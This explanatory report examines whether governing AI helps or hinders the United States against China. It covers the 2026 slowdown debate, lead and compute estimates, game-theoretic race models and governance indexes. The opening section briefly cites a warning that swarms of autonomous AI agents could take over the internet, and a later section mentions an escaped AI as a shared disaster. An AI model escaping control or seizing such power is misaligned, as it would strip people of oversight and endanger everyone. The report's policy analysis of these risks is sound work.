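# The United States, China and AI Governance: Does the Ability to Govern AI Bring a Strategic Advantage?

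## What is the dispute about, and where do the two countries stand?

AI governance is how states steer artificial intelligence. They pass and enforce laws, fund research and computing centres, and keep sensitive technology from other countries. The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments do all of this to some degree. Many American politicians and company leaders describe AI as a race with China and conclude that rules for AI developers are a handicap. Their critics answer that a state able to govern AI well will end up with better AI and more power.

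In September 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI replied in three words (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He did not think voluntary action by one company would be enough (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

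The replies from Washington were mostly about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN the next day that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, as quoted in the Fox News report *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). President Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to the International Business Times report *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

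The two camps are closer than these lines suggest. Amodei also asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. Bessent wants AI companies to answer for the harm they cause, and *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refuses to let the government shield them from liability. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several Chinese commentators who see both camps as trying to contain China. They leave out the safety incidents behind Amodei's call, but they are right that nearly everyone in the American debate wants to keep the American lead. The two camps disagree about whether binding limits on developers would endanger that lead.

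### The terms of the argument

*Governance capacity* is a state's ability to make, enforce and revise rules and programmes for AI. It depends on legal powers, skilled staff, information and money, and a government can have much more of one than another. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety.

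A government can use this capacity in three ways. It can *promote* its own AI industry, as the Trump administration does when it fast-tracks data-centre projects. It can *restrain* that industry, as China does when it requires providers of generative AI to file their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments. And it can *deny* technology to a rival, as the United States has done since October 2022 by limiting sales of advanced chips to China. People who say that governance slows a country down nearly always mean restraint. Many of them want more promotion and some want more denial, both of which require capable officials.

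A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as Mythos 5 was in the summer of 2026. Building and running such models takes *compute*, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. The *lead* is the time the country behind would need to match the leading country's best current model. If Chinese companies need until June 2027 to match the best American model of December 2026, the American lead in December 2026 is six months.

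A lead in AI, including one in adoption or influence, becomes a *strategic advantage* when a state can turn it into lasting economic, military or diplomatic power. It could do so, for instance, if foreign governments had built their public services on its companies' models and could not easily switch. *Unilateral restraint* means limiting one's own development or use of a technology before a rival has agreed to do the same. An example would be an American law that capped the compute for training new models without a matching Chinese commitment.

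### Two opposing claims

The first claim is that regulation slows a country's AI development and so reduces its power. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, said the United States should beat China by out-innovating it and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this view policy. Its first line describes a race for "global dominance", and its measures include removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

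There is a serious argument that regulating AI could help China overtake the United States. AI is useful to factories, spies and armies, so the country with the best models gains in all three fields. AI systems now also help to build their successors, so a small lead could grow. Licences and mandatory tests slow this process while the rival's engineers keep working. A government can add safety rules later, but it may not be able to regain the lead. And if China would ignore any limit it had not agreed to, American restraint would not slow it down. Amodei himself made a version of this case in 2023, when he told the Senate that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

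The second claim is that capable government makes AI safer and more trusted, and that a country with such a government ends up stronger, so it does not have to trade power for safety. One argument for this is that rushing also causes delays. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack also argues that a lead is an illusion if a rival can steal the model. Few companies can defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service without the state's help.

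Trust matters partly because people who fear AI can obstruct it. While Bessent was warning about China, American state legislators were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. On this view, government is too slow and needs to be able to act faster.

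### What each claim has to prove

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has taken the first claim apart most carefully. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes strategic sense only if three premises all hold:

1. The lead lasts. A burst of speed without rules must produce a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
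2. Rules cause real delay. Licences, safety tests and disclosure duties must cost enough time to matter, so that dropping them yields a meaningful gain in speed.
3. The speed is worth more than the safety. Getting to the frontier first must add more to national security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri thinks all three claims fail. He disputes the first by pointing to how fast AI spreads. Having a model of a given ability process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $20 in late 2022 and seven cents two years later, which let poorer competitors do what only rich ones could do before. Developers released about two thirds of 2023's foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) as open source. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change employers. Supporters of the first claim grant some of this. Bessent told Congress in September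 2026 that Chinese firms practise *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), as Revell reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026).

But "the lead lasts" can mean that a particular American model stays unmatched or that the United States stays in first place. Abiri's evidence bears mainly on the first meaning, showing that rivals soon match any particular American model. It does not show that the United States loses first place, since an American company may have released a new model by the time a Chinese company matches the old one, and a country could stay six months ahead for ten years this way. Whether such a lead is worth anything depends on the third premise. Abiri accepts this, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

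The second premise also needs care, because some delays happen once and others accumulate. A test that holds back every release by one month shortens the lead by one month in total, while a rule that slows research by ten percent shortens it by more than a month every year it is in force. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often cause neither kind of delay and may even speed up work, since companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, so applying it to AI is an inference.

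Even if Abiri is right on every point, showing that racing without rules is a poor strategy does not prove the second claim, that governing AI brings an advantage. Defenders of that claim have to show that a government, with its existing staff and laws, can write rules that prevent serious accidents or thefts and can revise them as the technology changes. They then have to show that customers, soldiers or allies adopt AI sooner because of those rules. They also have to show, though they seldom discuss it, that the country that governs keeps some of the gain to itself, since a benefit shared equally by everyone gives no country an advantage. If AI techniques spread within months, safety techniques may spread as well, and a rival could copy the results of American caution without doing the work.

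### How the race argument reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from there. Also in 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

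The argument then moved from company testimony into policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended more research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and senior officials became more worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

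Others used the same premise to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release. The campaign claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law.

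The race has been used to justify chip controls, military budgets and deregulation, but the people who invoke it disagree about what winning means. Many in the Biden administration thought it meant reaching AGI. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said it means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell more freely abroad. Transformer puts much weight on the companies' interest in the race story, though its own main funder also paid for work at two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's policy. These interests don't show that the argument is wrong. Whether China sees itself in the same race is a separate question.

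### How far apart the two countries are

Autumn 2026 estimates of the American lead in AI agree fairly well. In early October Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November Dan Wang, a writer on China, put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Parrack speaks of a few months. These are all expert judgements without a margin of error.

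Test scores give a different impression. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The American model's rating was 9.3 percent higher in January 2024 but only 1.7 percent higher in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The 2026 edition of the index puts the overall gap at 2.7 percent, which Qi cites to show how close China has come. If that figure uses the same measure as the 1.7 percent from February 2025, the gap has stopped closing.

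One country's best models can score only two or three percent higher than the other's and still be six months ahead. The score gap measures how much better one model is at a given moment, while the lead measures how long the other side needs to reach the same level. The two are linked by the speed of progress. If the best models gain *r* points a month on a test, and the follower is *L* months behind, the gap is about *r* × *L* points. With a six-month lead, the gap is 24 points on a test where models improve by four points a month, but only 0.6 points on an old test where scores are near the maximum and rise by 0.1 points a month. The gap is smaller on the old test because it has too few hard questions left, although the follower is still six months behind.

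Percentage gaps on Arena can also be converted into how often users should prefer the leading model's answer. The site's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference in points determines how often one player should beat the other. If the leader is rated 1,400, a gap of 1.7 percent is about 24 points, and users should prefer the leader's answer in about 53 of 100 comparisons. At 9.3 percent, they should prefer it in about two out of three. The models had become hard to tell apart on everyday questions, but this is weak evidence about long and difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in software, where a modest difference in ability can decide whether a model succeeds at all. Months of lead are a better guide to who can do something first than test scores, which are more useful for judging whether a customer would notice a difference.

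The gap in compute is much larger. Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, gives the same ratio, putting the American share of the world's total at about 70 percent and China's at about 10. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one, and Abiri cites an estimate of about ten to one from the spring of 2025. If the American share is 70 percent, these ratios put China's between 7 and 10 percent. Because the estimates come from different authors, the differences between them do not show that the gap is narrowing, and Wang thinks it is still widening. Bessent expects the American share to reach 80 percent by 2028, as IANS reported in *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026), but his government is promoting the build-out.

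National totals also overstate the gap between individual companies. Parrack puts one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, well below the national ratio. Chinese labs also rent or smuggle some of the chips they need, so a count of the chips in China can leave out some that Chinese companies use.

China's advantage is in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang used to think China would win in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage, because of its electricity, its larger number of researchers and its efforts to bring AI into the whole economy. He has since changed his mind, partly because he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to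 the best American ones.

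## What do models of technology races say about caution?

A country that is some months ahead can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead, but how cautious depends on how its rival responds. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose. Their models can show which facts determine whether a country can be cautious without falling behind, though each camp in the American debate would dislike some of the results. The models cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do, and most of the numbers in them are illustrative.

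### Two games that look alike

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the second state's response leaves both worse off. This can happen even if neither state wants domination. Competition over AI seems especially prone to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily disagree about where the balance of power lies.

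The security dilemma describes how fear spreads between states. It can arise in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, though people often equate it with the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even when it knows that its rival will hold back. In a stag hunt, each state prefers mutual caution to any other outcome and races only because it fears that the other will.

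The two games can differ only in the risk of catastrophe when one country races alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives survival a value of 1 and control of the technology an extra 4, which the countries split if both race or both hold back. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. A country that races alone therefore has an 80 percent chance of surviving and a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The last column of the table changes only the risk from a lone racer, raising it to 40 percent.

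| This state | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| is careful | is careful | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| races | is careful | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| races | races | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| is careful | races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 against a careful rival, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 against a rival that races. Both states therefore race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both were careful. In the stag hunt, racing against a careful rival yields only 2.2, so a state that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from a lone racer passes 34 percent.

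In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains little by showing goodwill. It has to change the payoffs, for instance through inspections that would expose a cheating rival in time to respond. In a stag hunt, each side only has to convince the other that it will hold back, so one side's caution may encourage the other to be cautious too. Announcing an intention to win whatever the consequences could therefore start a race in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does no harm because the rival was going to race anyway.

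Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for accidents, so pausing can only reduce a country's security. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), other researchers (Katzke and Futerman, and Young) call the race a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) because racing makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

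Much of the disagreement over which game describes the race is about how dangerous the technology is. A government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely sees a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried government sees a stag hunt. The two countries can also be in different games. If Washington would match Chinese caution but Beijing would race regardless, reassurance from Washington would not make Beijing more cautious.

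Greater danger does not always make cooperation easier. Gan also considers a scenario in which a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. In that scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating on a joint pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, so the rival can cheat without provoking a race, a situation game theorists call chicken.

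### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

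A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds AI safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. *Enmity* ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is its own chance of avoiding disaster, just under *s* − *D*. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard. So the laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

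*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or, rearranged, *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues explain this result in one line. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later recovered it as a limiting case of a more general model.

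If the lead is *D* = 0.3, the laggard draws level by taking 0.3 less safety than the leader. When enmity *e* is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. At *e* = 0.5 it can choose 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. At *e* = 0.3 or below it can take every precaution and still win. Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity does.

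The model also contains an exact version of the argument against unilateral restraint. Go back to *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, and suppose the leader's government forces it to take every precaution. The laggard can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it does. The leader has lost the race, as opponents of regulation would predict. Yet the risk of disaster has fallen from 70 percent to about 30, because the laggard can win without cutting so many corners. A half-hearted rule does worse. If the government demands a safety level of 0.5, the laggard wins with just under 0.2, so the leader loses *and* the risk rises to about 80 percent. (At *e* = 1 the lower risk under the strict rule is no comfort to the leader, who thinks the rival's success as bad as a disaster.)

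### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and *µ* with equal likelihood. A large *µ* means that ability decides the race and corner-cutting buys little. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
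|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions. A team without this information weighs the average benefit of cutting corners, while one that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to cut more. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on *µ* and *e*.

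More teams usually mean more risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of several teams is seldom weak. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

This does not show that secrecy is safe. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, even by a small margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, which sets how reliably a better score leads to victory. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 95 percent of the time at *m* = 10 but only 57 percent at *m* = 1. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and both sides usually take more care.

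Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for countries to know each other's capability. If they learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, the greater danger is that a country wrongly thinks it is behind. They cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four.

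Where AI falls on this scale is debatable. Companies often overtake one another, and customers can hardly tell the best models apart, which suggests low decisiveness. But decisiveness would be high if small leads started to grow because AI helps to build its successors.

### What a government can change

In the formula *D*/*e*, total safety always costs one unit of capability. Call that price *k* instead, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. The same steps then give

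*s* = *D*/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1.

Governance capacity can change all three terms. A government lengthens the lead *D* by promoting its own industry, protecting it from theft or denying chips to the rival. It lowers *k*, the amount that safety slows development, if it has inspectors who understand the models, decides quickly and requires only informative tests. Diplomacy can reduce *e*. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by twelve months and its lead is six. At *e* = 1, the leader can take half of the precautions without falling behind. If a better regulator cuts the delay to six months, the leader can take them all, so on this reading an incompetent regulator reduces safety as well as speed.

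The terms also affect one another. Suppose chip controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but anger the rival enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. With *k* = 1, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 50 percent. Real export controls may or may not have this effect, but a longer lead does not improve safety if gaining it increases hostility too much.

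Gan's model suggests which ways of lengthening a lead work best. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. In the illustrative scenario, it is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Halving the rate at which knowledge leaks would add 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, would add only 1.3 months. Security against theft therefore seems more effective, but Gan leaves out the cost of either measure, and the 81 percent comes from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement.

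Better safety knowledge does not always lower the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a military technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster.

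In one modeled race with low enmity (0.3), both states hold back from the most powerful version of the technology if each use carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If researchers reduce that risk to 16 percent, both states deploy the version at once, and a disaster becomes more likely over the whole race. Economists call this risk compensation, and it also occurs when drivers speed up because they have better brakes. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version and can hardly become more reckless. When enmity is high, improvements start to reduce the danger sooner.

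Stafford and colleagues also find that a longer lead is not always safer. A laggard with no chance of winning gives up, and a country that is level with its rival can wait for a safer version. The danger is greatest between these positions, when a country badly wants to avoid losing and is just capable enough to win by taking risks with safety. Its recklessness can push the leader into deploying early as well. Pushing China further behind could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind it ends up. They warn against turning the result into a general rule and recommend reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

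### Races without a finish line

In every race model discussed so far except Gan's, the game ends when someone wins. That fits the idea that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains lasting dominance, but it fits ordinary competition much less well, since an American company can lead in December and still have to sell a better model in June.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line between two companies. They think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company advances at a speed it chooses between 0 and 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge. Each company's profit rises with its own progress at rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller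 rate *β*.

If the disaster rate is the same at any distance above safety knowledge, the outcome depends on where that rate falls relative to two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both companies earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so they race. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, all-out racing cannot last, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, racing and keeping pace are both stable. Both companies would earn more by keeping pace, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower disaster rates.

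This is compatible with what Stafford and colleagues found. In both models, a discovery that makes reckless development less deadly lowers the disaster rate and so encourages racing. But faster safety research reduces the incentive to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because there is less to gain from outrunning it. A government that wants to use its capacity well would therefore fund work that helps safety keep up with new models, and be warier of fixes that only make it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that when the risk is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, much as in a stag hunt.

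These regions also help show when regulation is useful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out separately when safe behaviour is best for all the teams in a race and when it spreads among them without outside pressure. A rule is most useful where safety is best for the group but does not spread. If it spreads anyway, the rule is redundant, and if the group does better by taking the risk, the rule is excessive. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the case for a rule is strongest between the two cutoffs, where it could move both companies from racing to an outcome that both prefer. Below the lower cutoff, a rule would cost the companies money, but it could still be worthwhile for everybody else, since the companies in the model count only their own lost profits.

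Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness. If companies can hide their internal models for a while, one that cheats builds a lead before its rival can react, and restraint is harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, information does harm because teams can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can also use it to respond to a rival that cheats, which discourages cheating. Proposals for a joint pause depend so heavily on verification for the same reason.

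Gan's model keeps a finish line, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and follows the race month by month. In the model, a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. But some domestic rules increase the global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up while taking fewer precautions. The timing of a rule can therefore matter as much as its strictness.

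How much a pause helps depends heavily on whether the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes the race. Gan's figures are based on the assumption that it does, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a pause can have almost no effect. A two-year pause by both countries then leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent under the first assumption. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but the first seems optimistic, because a rival's AI could stay dangerous after the other country has finished.

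### Who is racing, and who gets hurt?

Most of these models assume that a disaster hurts both sides equally. A stolen cyberweapon or an escaped AI might do that, but a failed weapon or a crashed power grid could hurt mainly the country that built it. Stafford and colleagues tried this variation and their main results held, though a state no longer has a reason to race to prevent the other's accident. Governments may also differ in how much they mind disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that minds them less takes less care, and that a more cautious rival then takes less care too.

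The models also treat each country as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes only the United States and China, and lists among its limitations that companies and smaller states may be racing too. This is a serious gap for the American side, because much of the speed may come from American companies racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs with no foreign rival. The labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. If all three followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 percent to about 4 percent. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because the others slow down only partly.

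A government could in principle impose such a rule without China's agreement, but the risk of being overtaken by China limits how strict the rule could be. In Gan's two-country model, the labs' ideal rule would have them spend 0.06 percent of their compute on capabilities research, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. If they instead cut that share from 50 percent to 2.5 percent, they would stay ahead to the end, and the global risk would fall from 80 percent to 57 percent. They can cut this much because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace, and because progress slows proportionally less than research compute is cut. If China's own research is faster than that, the labs could cut less without losing their lead.

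In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, although the audits could still make AI systems safer. Formal models provide a stronger case for rules that bind every lab than for pledges that leave each lab free to speed up.

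All of the race models also assume that safety and speed compete for the same resources, which need not be true of every precaution. The failed training runs and forced pauses that delayed OpenAI resulted from moving too fast. A precaution that prevents such delays has a negative *k*, so even a country that cared only about winning would take it. Other precautions do slow development. None of these papers estimates *k* from actual regulation, although how much caution a country can take without falling behind depends on *k* as much as on its lead.

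## Does regulation slow innovation or help it?

Evidence on how much regulation slows innovation comes from several research groups that rank countries by how well they govern AI, and from economists who have tracked what happened to companies when particular laws took effect. The rankings are weak evidence about cause and effect.

### Ranking countries by how well they govern AI

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments on how well they can use AI to benefit the public for the latest Government AI Readiness Index, a widely cited ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. They used 69 indicators under six headings. The United States ranks first and China eighth, up from 23rd a year earlier. Some of China's rise may reflect a change of method, since earlier editions measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services.

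Two of the headings matter most here. "Governance" covers a government's principles for AI and how it puts them into practice. "Development and diffusion" covers the AI industry, the supply of skilled people and the spread of AI through the economy, so it comes closest to measuring AI strength.

| Country | Overall rank | Governance | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
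| United States | 1 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 92.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| China | 8 | 91.1 | 49.0 | 74.7 |
| Ireland | 17 | 94.6 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| Estonia | 21 | 90.0 | 99.6 | 46.0 |

On governance the United States is only 27th, behind Uruguay and the Philippines, yet no country comes near it on development and diffusion. Over the whole list, the two scores do rise together. The twenty highest-ranked countries average 87 points for governance and 65 for development and diffusion, while the twenty lowest average 16 and 13. Within the top twenty, however, the link disappears. The correlation there is about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which with so few countries amounts to no relationship at all. (The selection pushes the figure down somewhat, because a country with weak governance reaches the top twenty only if it does well elsewhere.)

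Chinese researchers also publish rankings. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, compare 40 countries on 43 indicators and put China first and the United States second, reversing the previous year's order. They attribute the change mainly to President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, so the United States lost first place mainly because it had fewer rules. *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, puts the United States ahead of China by 77.5 points to 71.4, with the next six countries between 45 and 58. Both indexes include AI capability as one of four components, which partly explains why their totals correlate with AI strength.

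The indexes also contradict one another. Zeng and colleagues list Ireland among the countries whose governance tools lag behind their AI industry, but Ireland has the highest governance score in the world in the Oxford index. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Haag (2025) compared four technology and AI indexes and found that they ranked China anywhere from second to 30th. Outsiders see little of what the Chinese government does with AI, and Iida and colleagues think their index probably ranks China too low.

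### Why a ranking cannot show cause

The main problem, which better data would not solve, is that rich countries tend to have both more AI and more governance. In the AGILE Index, high-income countries average 48 points for AI development and 58 for governance instruments such as laws and strategies, compared with 24 and 38 for other countries. Wealth pays for both laboratories and ministries, so AI development and governance could rise together even if neither affected the other.

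Innovation can also influence regulation. A country with a large AI industry has more to govern and more reason to write rules. Or innovative countries may avoid burdensome rules, which would make those rules look more harmful than they are. Any study of who leads at the frontier has only two cases, the United States and China, which also differ in income, political system and access to chips. No statistical method can isolate the effect of governance by comparing just these two countries.

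CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* gives "governance matters more than technology alone" as its first lesson from the ranking. The scores are compatible with that claim, but they would look much the same if governance made no difference.

### The French companies that stay small

To measure a rule's effect, economists need to compare similar companies, only some of which must obey it. French labour law makes this possible. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A company with 49 employees has none of these duties, although it is otherwise much like one with 51.

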